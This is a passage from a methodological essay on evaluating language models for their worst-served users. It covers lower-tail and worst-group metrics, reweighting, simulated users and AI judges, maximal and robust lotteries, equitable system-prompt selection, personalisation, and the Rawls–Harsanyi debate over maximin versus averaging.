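At 10%, the ordinary lower-tail mean is user 10's utility. The worst-case score is the average for users 9 and 10, because the recorded attributes, Z, don't distinguish them. This makes the score less sensitive to one person's bad luck, but it can also miss differences related to anything Z leaves out. The method needs no group labels in the sense that nobody has to decide which combinations of attributes matter, but somebody still has to record the attributes. If nobody records dialect, the method can't show that dialect speakers get worse answers unless other attributes happen to reveal it.

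In practice μ(Z) is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other parts to train a program that predicts a person's score from their attributes.
3. Find the cut-off below which a share α of the predictions fall.
4. In the part set aside, average the lowest share α of the predictions.
5. Correct that average by adding the mean difference between actual and predicted scores among people below the cut-off.
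6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

If exactly a share α of the people set aside fall below the cut-off, steps 4 and 5 together give those people's actual mean score. In that case, the method is a more elaborate way of choosing the worst group on some of the data and scoring it on the rest. The predictions will contain errors, but Li and colleagues prove that with the correction in step 5, the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples if those errors shrink fast enough as the data grow. In a modest sample, a poor predictor would select the wrong people and make the worst-served group look better off than it is.

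An evaluator who can't decide on α can instead set a minimum acceptable mean score and find the smallest α at which W(α) reaches it. Li and colleagues call this α a *certificate of robustness*, and lower is better. With a minimum of 60, A's certificate is 51%, because every subpopulation with at least 51% of users averages 60 or more, but some smaller ones don't. B's is 0%, because both groups average more than 60.

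Li and colleagues tried the method on four programs that classify satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average error, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the best worst-case score. CLIP WiSE-FT was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, the hardest region, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. Choosing by worst-case score on old data would therefore have picked the program that was most accurate on new data, though this is one success, among only four programs.

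In a second test, on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, programs that predict the right dose made errors for the worst-off 5% of patients that were up to six times the average. Neither test involved a chatbot. Public arena votes would be a poor place to start testing chatbots this way, because visitors don't state their age, education or first language.

### Who is missing from the data

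None of these corrections helps with people who never took part. Arena's voters volunteer to compare chatbots, so someone who tried a chatbot twice, got useless answers and gave up is unlikely to be among them.

The same problem is worse for a company that surveys only its current users. If users 9 and 10 stop using model A, its mean score rises from 74 to 88.75 and its minimum from 10 to 80, although nobody is better served. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Hashimoto and colleagues on the feedback loop this can create, in which poor service drives away an underrepresented group and leaves the developer with even less data about it. The only direct remedy is to find former users and survey them too.

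When a sample includes a group but underrepresents it, evaluators can *reweight* the sample to match a census. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the ten-user example, the minority makes up 20% of the sample. If it were 40% of the population, its members would each have a weight of 2 and the others 0.75. A's mean would fall to 59.25 and B's to 67.75, which would put B first. The two models would tie if the minority were about 27% of the population.

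Reweighting changes the mean, the quantiles and the lower-tail mean. It doesn't change the mean of a predefined group if everyone in the group has the same weight, so a worst-group score is less affected by an unrepresentative sample. Large weights also make estimates noisier. If people aged 55 and over are 7.4% of a sample of 1,000 (their share on Showdown) and 30% of the target population, each needs a weight of about 4, and the weighted mean is roughly as precise as an unweighted mean from 570 people. Reweighting also assumes that the older people who volunteered resemble those who didn't, which is doubtful when volunteering depends on liking chatbots.

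Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit a better sample in late 2023. They included at least 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas for other regions. The UK and US samples still differed somewhat from the census, and the full sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Everyone spoke English, and only 10% were completely unfamiliar with language models. All participants did paid online tasks, so people who rarely use a computer were missing too.

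Kirk and colleagues also varied the panel's size from 10 to 100 people in their simulation of panels that choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model with a lower mean rating in the population. Panels of 100 American men made worse choices for Americans in general than representative panels of the same size. But even panels of 100 gave noisy results, with first place spread fairly evenly among the top ten models across repeated samples. The relationship between panel size and noise still applies, although the models tested are now obsolete. This noise is a reason for caution about the regional differences in the same study, such as Mistral-7B's rise of seven places among African participants.

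### Can simulated users or AI judges fill the gaps?

Since people are hard to recruit, many developers replace them with language models, which either play the customer or judge the answers. Either method could supply thousands of ratings for a group with only six members, but the ratings would be useful only if they were accurate.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. Participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o agent to complete tasks such as changing an order. To choose the tasks, the researchers first ran each candidate five times with a simulated customer. They then selected three tasks at each level of success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design.

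The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average. It succeeded 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American English, and 33.4% with those aged 55 and over, though there were only 22 people in that last group. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the success rate for speakers of African American English by more than ten points.

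Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. Part of this gap may be due to selection. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one in three chance of failing all five attempts, so its true success rate on some of the "0%" tasks was probably above zero. This doesn't affect the comparison between dialects, because both groups did tasks from the same set.

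The researchers checked a sample of failures by hand. Real users had caused 62% of the failures that involved them, for example by misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it, compared with 40% for simulated users. Some of the human mistakes may come from the experiment, since participants were following written instructions about someone else's order, whereas real customers would know what they had bought.

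*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and rarely frustrated, and they gave consistently more positive feedback. Agents also succeeded more often with them than with real people. Such simulators are least useful for studying badly served users, because they leave out the confusion and annoyance that would identify those users. Better instructions may help a little, since Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite brought the results closer to those of some of the groups they had represented worst.

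AI judges had trouble even when given real users' information. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a deep-research tool that searches scientific papers and writes a report suited to a particular researcher. It did well in automated tests with synthetic users. The researchers then interviewed 21 people for 90 minutes each as they used it. Participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, but their complaints revealed nine common faults that the tests had missed, such as overstating what a user knew or suggesting a search too narrow to be useful.

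Balepur and colleagues next asked four language models to predict which outputs users had liked. The models saw the same material as the users, a definition of each fault and six examples. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better.

Accuracy is a crude measure here, which makes the result less damning. A judge that caught half of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones would also be right two thirds of the time, and its flags would still help to find unhappy users. The program that always answers "satisfied" would never find any. The test was also deliberately hard, since one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. Balepur and colleagues accept that other prompts, or a judge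 trained on more data, might do better. Still, their results give no reason to trust an off-the-shelf judge to find dissatisfied users.

A judge can still supplement human ratings if the evaluator corrects its scores the way Li and colleagues correct their predictions. Suppose a judge's scores for a model average 70 across a large group. For 50 members who also rated the answers themselves, the judge's scores average 72 and their own average 60. The judge's average is 12 points too high for these members, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 70 − 12 = 58. The evaluator has to make this correction separately for each group, since Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the errors differ between groups.

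If the judge's ratings have a correlation of r with human ratings, the best version of the correction reduces the sampling variance by a fraction r². The best-informed judge that Wang and colleagues tested reached a correlation of 0.36. At that level, 100 human ratings with the correction would be about as informative as 115 without it, which may be too small a gain to justify the extra work.

### A procedure for one evaluation

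Someone comparing a few models for a known population could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the population, the measure and the smallest group that matters before collecting data.** "The mean utility of the worst-served 10% of our customers" is specific enough. Deciding afterwards makes it easy to pick whichever result looks most striking.
2. **List the groups to compare, and record other attributes as well.** Language, age, education, experience with AI and type of task are good candidates. The recorded attributes make it possible to search for groups that nobody thought of.
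3. **Recruit by quota, and include former users.** If utilities within a group have a standard deviation of 20 points, estimating the group's mean to within 5 points takes about 62 people.
4. **Have each person use every model, with at least two tasks per model.** Comparing models on the same people removes differences in how strictly they rate, and the repeated tasks make it possible to estimate noise. Where a task has a checkable result, record success as well as satisfaction.
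5. **Calculate each person's utility for each model, then the group means with confidence intervals.** Count each person once, and reweight to the population for the overall mean, quantiles and lower-tail mean.
6. **Subtract the sampling variance before reporting any measure of spread.** If nothing is left, say that the data show no reliable differences between users, which is weaker than saying that there are none.
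7. **Look for the worst-served group in one half of the people and score it in the other, then swap.** With a few thousand people and good attributes, use the worst-case method instead. With a few hundred, keep to the listed groups.
8. **Shrink the scores of small groups, but print the unshrunken means and sample sizes next to them.**
9. **Recruit new people from any group that looks badly served, and repeat the test with them.** If the low score persists, ask them what went wrong. A score of 15 doesn't tell a developer whether the answers were wrong, condescending or in the wrong language.

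## Does the choice of metric change which model is chosen?

The choice of metric matters in practice only if it changes which model is chosen. It does in the ten-user example, where model A has the better mean but model B does better on the worst-case measures. On real data, Diaz found that leximin and the mean often ranked search systems differently but mostly ranked recommenders the same way. Researchers have also tried choosing language models, instructions and single answers to benefit the worst-served people, and the choice of metric sometimes made very little difference.

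### Maximal lotteries

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, worked with the kind of votes that leaderboards already collect. They start from a *margin matrix*, a table with one row and one column for each model. The entry for model *i* against model *j* is

M(i, j) = (votes for i − votes for j) / (votes for i + votes for j)

The margin M(i, j) is 1 if model *i* wins every vote against model *j*, 0 if the two tie and −1 if *i* loses every vote. The win rate is ½ + ½ × M(i, j), so a margin of 0.6 means *i* wins 80% of the time. The matrix keeps the result for every pair, whereas Bradley-Terry gives each model one score. The matrix can therefore represent a cycle, in which most voters prefer model 1 to model 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

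In a cycle, no single model beats all the others. A *maximal lottery* instead gives each model a probability, chosen to maximize the expected win rate against whichever rival model does best against the mix. This win rate is never below 50%. In a perfectly even cycle of three models, as in rock-paper-scissors, each model gets a probability of one third.

If one model beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the ten-user example that model is A, so the lottery does not help users 9 and 10. Adding three poor models to the list in that example put B ahead of A on comparisons won, but it would not change the lottery, because A would still beat every rival by a majority.

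Khalaf and colleagues' main objection to maximal lotteries is that a small change in who votes can change them completely. They illustrate this with three models and two groups of users:

| Pair | Win rate among English speakers | Win rate among Spanish speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 over model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 over model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 over model 3 | 80% | 20% |

If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and gets all the probability. If they cast 49%, model 1 narrowly loses to model 3, which creates a cycle. The maximal lottery then gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 the remaining 1%. A two-point change in the mix of voters would therefore give about half of the English speakers model 3, their least preferred model.

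### Robust lotteries

A *robust lottery* is the mix with the highest win rate in the least favourable combination of rival model and user groups. With full robustness, the groups' sizes don't matter, and the mix has to do as well as possible in whichever group it does worst. These are the lowest win rates for three choices in the same example:

| Choice | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Guaranteed win rate |
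| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 alone | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| One third of each model | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Two thirds model 1, one third model 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The last row is the best possible. When English speakers compare this mix with model 1, two thirds of the comparisons are model 1 against itself, which counts as a 50% win rate, and one third are model 2 against model 1, which model 2 wins 20% of the time. The average is 40%. When Spanish speakers compare the mix with model 3, model 1 wins 20% of the time and model 2 wins 80%, which also averages 40% with the same weights. More weight on model 1 would lower the Spanish speakers' average, and less would lower the English speakers' average.

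No mix can guarantee more than 50%, because the rival could be the same mix. A guarantee of 40% is therefore only 10 percentage points below the upper limit.

Full robustness ignores group size, so it treats a group of ten people like a group of ten million. An evaluator can choose a less extreme version by setting a *radius*, written ρ, the share of the total weight that may move from some groups to others. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 it is fully robust. If 70% of the voters in the example speak English, a radius of 0.1 allows any English-speaking share from 60% to 80%. Model 1 beats both rivals throughout that range, so it keeps all the probability. A radius of 0.3 allows any share from 40% to 100%, and the best mix becomes 91% model 1 and 9% model 2, with a guarantee of 47%.

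A *linear program*, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity under a list of straight-line constraints, can compute the mix. At full robustness it works as follows:

1. Let the unknowns be each model's probability and a number *t*, the guaranteed margin.
2. Require the probabilities to be zero or more and to add up to 1.
3. For every group and every rival model, require the mix's average margin over that rival in that group to be at least *t*.
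4. Find the probabilities that make *t* as large as possible.

With a smaller radius, step 3 applies to the weighted average over groups, using the worst weights the radius allows. Khalaf and colleagues show how to express this with a few extra unknowns, so the program grows only in proportion to the number of models times the number of groups. An evaluator can also add constraints, such as a maximum average price.

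### A robust lottery for the ten users

The eight majority users all prefer A to B and B to C, while the two minority users, 9 and 10, prefer B to C and C to A. Up to a radius of 0.3, the minority's weight can rise from 20% to no more than 50%, so A never loses to either rival and the lottery always picks A. At full robustness, the lottery picks A half the time and B half the time, with a guaranteed win rate of 25%. Either A or B alone would guarantee 0%, because both minority users prefer B to A and all the majority users prefer A to B.

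The lottery uses only votes, so it treats A and B symmetrically, even though each minority user loses much more utility under A than any majority user loses under B. Under the half-and-half mix, the minority's expected utility is 38.75, compared with 62.5 under B. The robust lottery and the worst-group score are both meant to protect the worst-served group, but they lead to different choices here because the lottery is based on wins and the score is based on utility.

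### Results on two leaderboards

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on public LMArena votes cast between April and July 2025. They kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 26,172 votes in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese.

The ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At full robustness, one calculation spread the weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. In another, which averaged the results over 200 random samples of the votes, the weight moved mainly towards o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The robust metric thus gave a shortlist that still included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the other models on it seem to depend on how the calculation is done.

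As the radius grew, the lowest win rate among the language groups rose, and the best-served groups lost some of their advantage, a decrease that Khalaf and colleagues call modest. They measured this on the fifth of the votes they had left out of the calculation. The same trade-off appeared on HUMAINE, Prolific's leaderboard, where they used 15 models and grouped voters by ethnicity. Grouping by age might show a larger effect, since Petrova and colleagues had found that rankings on HUMAINE varied about twice as much by age as by ethnicity.

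Testing on separate votes matters because the small groups have little data. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so Chinese prompts supplied about ten votes per pair on average. A win rate based on ten votes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and under full robustness the group with the noisiest results determines the mix of models. Even so, the overall win rate differed between the votes used in the calculation and the separate votes by only about 2 points for the fully robust lottery, compared with about 6 for the ordinary one. Spreading the weight over several models probably reduces the risk of favoring one that won by chance.

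Khalaf and colleagues also provide a formula for choosing the radius from the amount of data. For *K* groups and *n* votes, it gives

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) × ln(2/δ))

where δ is the acceptable chance that the true shares lie outside the radius. With four languages, 37,109 votes and δ = 5%, ρ is about 0.024. Uncertainty about the shares of each language among voters therefore justifies only a tiny radius. An evaluator who chooses a much larger one needs another reason, such as a user population that differs from the voters or a belief that small groups deserve more protection. The formula also treats each group's margins as known exactly, which they aren't with ten votes per pair.

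The evidence that languages disagree is weaker than it first appears. Khalaf and colleagues calculated a *reversal rate* for each pair of models, the probability that two groups drawn at random in proportion to their votes prefer different models. The five most disputed pairs on LMArena had rates of 42% to 47%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4, Opus led among the 54 votes in English, and Gemini led in Polish, Russian and Chinese, which had 32 votes between them. If *s* is the share of votes in languages that prefer the first model, the published rate equals

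2 × s × (1 − s) = 2 × (32/86) × (54/86) = 47%

The rate can't exceed 50%, and it depends on how many votes each language supplied, not on how strongly anyone disagreed, because a one-vote lead counts as much as a large one. If two models were equally good for everyone, most English votes would still favor one model while most votes in each of the other three languages favored the other about one time in eight. Chance could therefore easily produce five pairs like these among the 253. The improvement on separate votes is better evidence that the groups really differ.

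### What a mix means for one user

With a half-and-half mix of A and B, each conversation still uses only one of the models. If a company assigned each user a model at random, user 10 would have an even chance of a utility of 10 or 60, but would be certain to get 60 if everyone got B. If the company drew again for every conversation, user 10 would get terrible answers half the time. Either way, the expected mean utility would be 71.75, lower than the 74 from giving everyone A.

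The mix is more useful as a list of candidate models. If all ten users could try A and B and keep the one they preferred, nobody's utility would be below 60. Khalaf and colleagues similarly present robust lotteries as a way to find a set of complementary models.

Even so, a model can be on the list without being anyone's favourite. In the English and Spanish example, the robust lottery includes model 2, although model 1 beats it in 80% of comparisons in both languages. Model 2 is included because it beats model 3 among Spanish speakers. Model 3 gets no probability, although Spanish speakers prefer it to model 1 in 80% of comparisons. The lottery is designed to avoid heavy defeats against any rival. Local stability is better suited to offering each group something it likes, because it requires that no large group prefers the same excluded model to everything on the list.

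### Choosing system prompts for the worst-served group

A company that has already picked its model can still change how the model answers through the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, compared ways of choosing system prompts for five models, in medicine and consumer finance. (GroupDRO, or group distributionally robust optimisation, means minimising the loss of the worst-off group.)

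The groups in this study are ways of phrasing a question. Each field had 60 questions, which the researchers rewrote in 24 ways. The finance versions combined two languages (English and Chinese), high or low financial literacy, high or low assets, and a direct, confused or mistaken way of asking. Another language model scored every answer for diluted information, completeness and practical usefulness, with lower scores being better. The 24 phrasings and three qualities give 72 combinations for each model and field. A finance expert checked 250 of the scores and gave exactly the same rating 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the quality.

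Without a system prompt, the worst of the 72 combinations scored between 0.22 and 0.71 points worse than the mean, depending on the model and field. Some of that gap is noise, as with the worst of any large set of scores. The effect of literacy is better established. Signs of low literacy made answers about 0.1 points worse on dilution and completeness in both fields, and the overall difference was larger than any of the 1,000 differences the researchers got by randomly swapping the labels.

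Xu and colleagues had 55 candidate system prompts for each field. They used 20 questions to choose among them and the other 40 to test the choice. One rule picked the prompt with the best mean score, and another picked the prompt whose worst combination was least bad. A third chose a weighted mix of prompts with the best worst combination, as long as its mean on the first 20 questions was no more than 0.5% worse than that of the best-average prompt. Averaged over the ten combinations of model and field, the results on the test questions were as follows:

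| Choice | Mean of all 72 | Mean of the worst quarter | Worst combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No system prompt | 2.12 | 2.34 | 2.50 |
| Best average | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| Best worst case, single prompt | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Best worst case, mix of prompts | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.17 |

Choosing a single prompt for its worst case had essentially no benefit over choosing by the average. In three of the ten settings the two rules gave the same scores, presumably because they picked the same prompt. In the other seven, choosing for the worst case made the worst combination on the test questions better three times and worse four times. The worst combination among 20 questions is a noisy guide to the worst among the next 40.

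The mix did slightly better than the prompt with the best average. It improved the worst combination by less than 2% on average, and made it slightly worse in two of the ten settings. The benefit for the worst quarter was also small, at 0.03 points, but it appeared in all ten settings and was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues report that the mix improved the worst combination by 13.7% on average, but that is compared with using no system prompt, and nearly nine tenths of that improvement came from using the prompt with the best average.

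Replacing the best-average prompt with the mix provided this protection while changing the mean score in the test data by less than 0.01 in either field. Slightly more individual scores got worse than got better, but the mean stayed level because the improvements were larger. A helped-hurt histogram would show this pattern, which a comparison of the means would miss.

Every mix gave weight to between two and six prompts, so no single prompt in the pool was best for everything. For the model GLM5 in medicine, one prompt gave more complete answers and the other gave more practical ones. A developer might do better to write one prompt that asks for both qualities than to choose between the two prompts at random, since a person who asks once gets only one answer.

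### When the welfare function made no difference

An earlier experiment at DeepMind directly compared several of the measures from the section on inequality. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to generate statements that a small group of people could accept. British participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement.

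Bakker and colleagues then used a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines individual utilities into one number, to pick a statement. Their functions were the power means, under another name, and they compared the ordinary mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. During training, they varied the function so that the examples would include statements chosen in different ways.

They then showed people the statements each function had picked. If the choice of function mattered, the statements picked by the minimum should have had the highest minimum agreement, and likewise for the other functions. None of the three had the expected advantage. In the only difference clearly larger than chance, statements picked by the mean got more agreement from the strongest dissenter than statements picked by the minimum, which is the opposite of what was expected.

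Picking by the mean did help dissenters. Compared with using a single statement from the same model without picking, it tended to raise the group's lowest agreement score along with the average. Bakker and colleagues think this partly explains the null result, since raising average agreement in a group of four or five usually means winning over some of the dissenters.

Prediction errors probably contributed too. If the reward model's errors for five people are independent, they partly cancel in the mean, leaving an error about 45% as large as for one person. The minimum may depend entirely on the prediction for one dissenter, in which case that prediction's full error remains. Choosing by the predicted minimum can therefore do worse than choosing by the predicted mean, even though the minimum is meant to reflect the right person.

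The 16 candidates also came from one model given the same opinions, so they may have been too similar for the choice of function to matter. Ding and colleagues found almost no difference between their welfare settings after training. Models A and B in the ten-user example differ from each other much more, as do some models on a public leaderboard. The null result is therefore weak evidence about choosing between such models, but it is a good reason to check that a worst-case rule improves the worst case on new data.

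### Letting users choose between providers

When users want different things, metrics conflict partly because everybody is given the same model. Brodkey and colleagues reduced the loss for the worst-affected group by serving people different mixes of coffee, and a market with several AI companies could do something similar. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would work even if no company shares its users' goals.

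In the mathematical model, each provider first commits to a policy, which is a way of conversing. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best, has a conversation and makes a decision. For example, a provider might be a drug company with an incentive to make its medical assistant recommend the company's own products. In the *personalised* version of the game, a provider can treat each user differently. In the *anonymous* version, it has to use one policy for everyone, as when a company releases a model that anyone can download.

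The main result concerns every user, not just the average one. It assumes that a provider's interests can be split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests are a positive combination of the corresponding parts across providers. In the personalised game, if no provider could gain by changing its own policy, the utility of user *i* is then at least

benchmark − 2ε_U − 2ε_P × (sum over providers of w/λ)

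The benchmark is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the relevant providers know. The terms ε_U and ε_P measure how far users and providers depart from the assumption. For each provider, *w* is the weight that its interests have within the user's own interests, and λ is how much the provider cares about what that user does.

The argument is by contradiction. If user 10 got much less than the benchmark, any of these providers could win user 10 over with a better policy, without changing anything for other users. At least one provider would gain by doing so, because user 10's interests are a positive combination of the providers' interests. The original situation therefore couldn't have been stable.

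The guarantee is weaker for people whom providers care little about. Suppose ε_U is 0, ε_P is 0.01 and only one provider matters to the user, with *w* = 1. If λ is 0.5, the user could fall 0.04 below the benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.02, the possible loss is 1, which is the whole scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A small minority that brings in little revenue could easily be in this position.

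Without personalisation, every user can do badly. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users, where both users want the same information. Provider 1 gains a little if user 1 learns it and loses more if user 2 does, while provider 2 has the opposite interests. Since a public policy informs both users or neither, each provider prefers to stay silent as long as the other does. With one choice of numbers, each user gets a utility of 0.01, compared with 1 under full information. The providers could also both reveal everything, and then neither could gain by going silent, because the users would go to the other one.

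Collina and colleagues checked their assumptions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Combinations of the models' preferences approximated the groups' preferences well, and more closely with more models, but some groups were harder to match. This supports the assumption about interests, but it doesn't test whether companies would compete as the theorem describes. The theorem also requires users to find the best provider for themselves, which people can't do if their employer has chosen the model.

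### Whom personalisation might leave worse off

A single provider can also personalise by predicting what each user wants, but the predictions may be wrong. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models recognise an answer that suits a particular person. Each of its 2,830 pairs has one answer that meets the user's stated criteria and one written to ignore them. Human checkers rated both kinds highly for accuracy and relevance, though the answers that ignored the criteria scored somewhat lower.

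Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result in any of the three subject areas, scoring 76% where guessing would give 50%. In the main test, general-purpose reward models like this one saw the question and the answers but no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute these models' success to overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. Reward models trained for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, although they used a much smaller language model and the researchers had to adapt them to a dataset with only one question per person.

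Average accuracy doesn't show how errors affect different users. In the ten-user example, a system that predicts whether each user prefers A or B, with 76% accuracy for every user, would raise expected mean utility from 74 to 77.9 compared with giving everyone A. The two minority users would gain 34 and 38 points, but the other eight would each lose 3.6 to 4.8 points because they would sometimes get B.

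A system that always predicts A would be right for eight users out of ten, an accuracy of 80%, but it would give users 9 and 10 the model that fails them. Ranked by accuracy alone, it would beat the system that helps them.

Ma and colleagues' data include only one question per person, so they can't show whether the errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Information about users can also make a model's answers worse, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues found with user biographies. A developer adding personalisation could check for this by asking the same users to rate answers with and without it, and counting how many prefer the answers without it.

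## Should the worst-served users decide the ranking?

In the ten-user example, model A has the higher mean and model B has the higher minimum. No experiment can show which matters more, because the answer depends on how one person's gain should weigh against another's loss. Philosophers and economists have argued about that for decades, mostly with incomes and medical care in mind. Applying their arguments to A and B takes extra steps that most of them never endorsed.

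### The case for the average

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) distinguishes personal preferences from moral ones in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* A rich man who favours capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he has to choose as if he had a 1/*n* chance of being each of the *n* people in society. Harsanyi argues that a rational person in that position would pick the option with the highest expected utility. With equal chances, expected utility is the average, so someone equally likely to be any of the ten users should choose A, which averages 74, over B, which averages 69.5.

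This supports the mean but not the win rate. The eight people who vote for A know they aren't user 10, so their votes are personal preferences in Harsanyi's sense.

The argument also needs the right kind of utility. Harsanyi uses a scale that economists infer from the gambles people accept. If someone pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000, he concludes that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to them as $5. Nobody has calibrated a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" in this way. One could ask people to choose between the two gambles that the models represent:

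- an 80% chance of service they would rate about 89 and a 20% chance of service they would rate 15 (model A)
- an 80% chance of about 71 and a 20% chance of about 63 (model B)

If most people chose the second, the ratings would understate how bad a 15 is. The average of their true utilities could then favour B, in which case someone who fully agreed with Harsanyi would choose B too.

Anyone who takes the ratings at face value has to accept that A would still rank first, with a mean of 71, even if it were completely useless to users 9 and 10 and scored 0 for both.

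### The case for the minimum

John Rawls also asks what people would choose without knowing their own position, but he denies that they could assign a probability to ending up in each position. He thinks they would not risk a basic standard of living for gains above it, so they would choose by the difference principle. As Harsanyi recounts, Rawls adds that a cautious choice is easier to justify to other people. He also thinks that putting others ahead of the worst-off person because they would benefit more treats that person only as a means.

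In the example, A is hard to justify to user 10, who would lose 50 points so that others could get somewhat better service. B is easier to justify to the majority, since none of them would lose more than 20 points.

Harsanyi replies with cases where the worst-off person gains very little. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Under the difference principle, the cancer patient gets the drug, which Harsanyi thinks is plainly wrong.

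Rankings of language models can have the same problem. Suppose an eleventh user gets almost nothing from any model, with a utility of 5 under A and 4 under B. Ranking by the minimum now puts A first, so one point for a user whom the choice barely affects outweighs the 45 and 50 points that users 9 and 10 lose under A. The mean utility of the two worst-served users handles this case better, since it is 7.5 for A and 32 for B.

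Rawls answered that his principle was never meant for decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi quotes him as calling it "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi finds this defence inept, because a country dividing medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same question as the doctor.

Even if Harsanyi is right about that, the restriction limits how far anyone can cite Rawls in support of a leaderboard. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions of a society, and by the worst-off he meant a representative member of the group with the worst prospects, whereas a model's worst-served user could be a wealthy lawyer. The difference principle might apply if a government made one chatbot the only way to claim benefits, but it gives little direct support to choosing an office's writing assistant by its score for the worst-served user.

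Harsanyi's other examples are weaker objections than they seem. In one, a person who follows the rule of always avoiding the worst outcome must refuse an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls this rule for choosing under uncertainty and the principle of fairness "two very different things", and gives reasons for the principle that don't rely on the rule. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not decision theory. On this reading, Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality.

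*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* calls the result a standoff. It finds the argument for the minimum unconvincing, but it also treats adding up utilities as only one of many rules that morality might require. Harsanyi himself accepts the minimum as a useful approximation in fields such as taxation, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people. Ratings share this advantage because ranking models by their minimum rating only requires that rating levels be comparable between users.

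### Priority and sufficiency

One family of rules between the mean and the minimum comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He begins with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which parents can either help the worse-off of their two children or give the other child a larger benefit. Nagel thinks helping the worse-off child is more urgent, but that a large enough benefit to the other could outweigh this urgency. Parfit generalises this into the *priority view*, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are.

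The view concerns how badly off someone is, not how they compare with others. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Someone who holds the view therefore sees nothing good in levelling down. Measures that match it, such as the power means with *p* below 1, give low utilities extra weight but still rise with every gain.

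Harsanyi's approach of averaging utilities can also lead to these formulas. If the step from 10 to 20 on the slider is worth more to a person than the step from 80 to 90, an average of true utilities will already favour the badly served. On the priority view, the first step matters more morally even if both are worth the same to the person. An evaluator who chooses a *p* below 1 could be correcting the ratings to reflect utility or expressing a moral view, and should explain which. Someone who does both without noticing will count the same concern twice.

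Harry Frankfurt argued instead that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. The matching measure for his *sufficiency view* is the share of users below a floor. The view combines a modest claim, that it's important for everyone to have enough, with a stronger one, that once they do, it makes no moral difference who has more. An evaluator who accepts only the modest claim can still set a floor and use the mean to choose among the models that clear it.

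Under that combined rule, if every user must reach the floor, B wins for any floor above 10 and up to 60. At 10 or below, A also qualifies, and above 60 no model does. The exact floor therefore matters less than it does when models are ranked only by the share of users below it.

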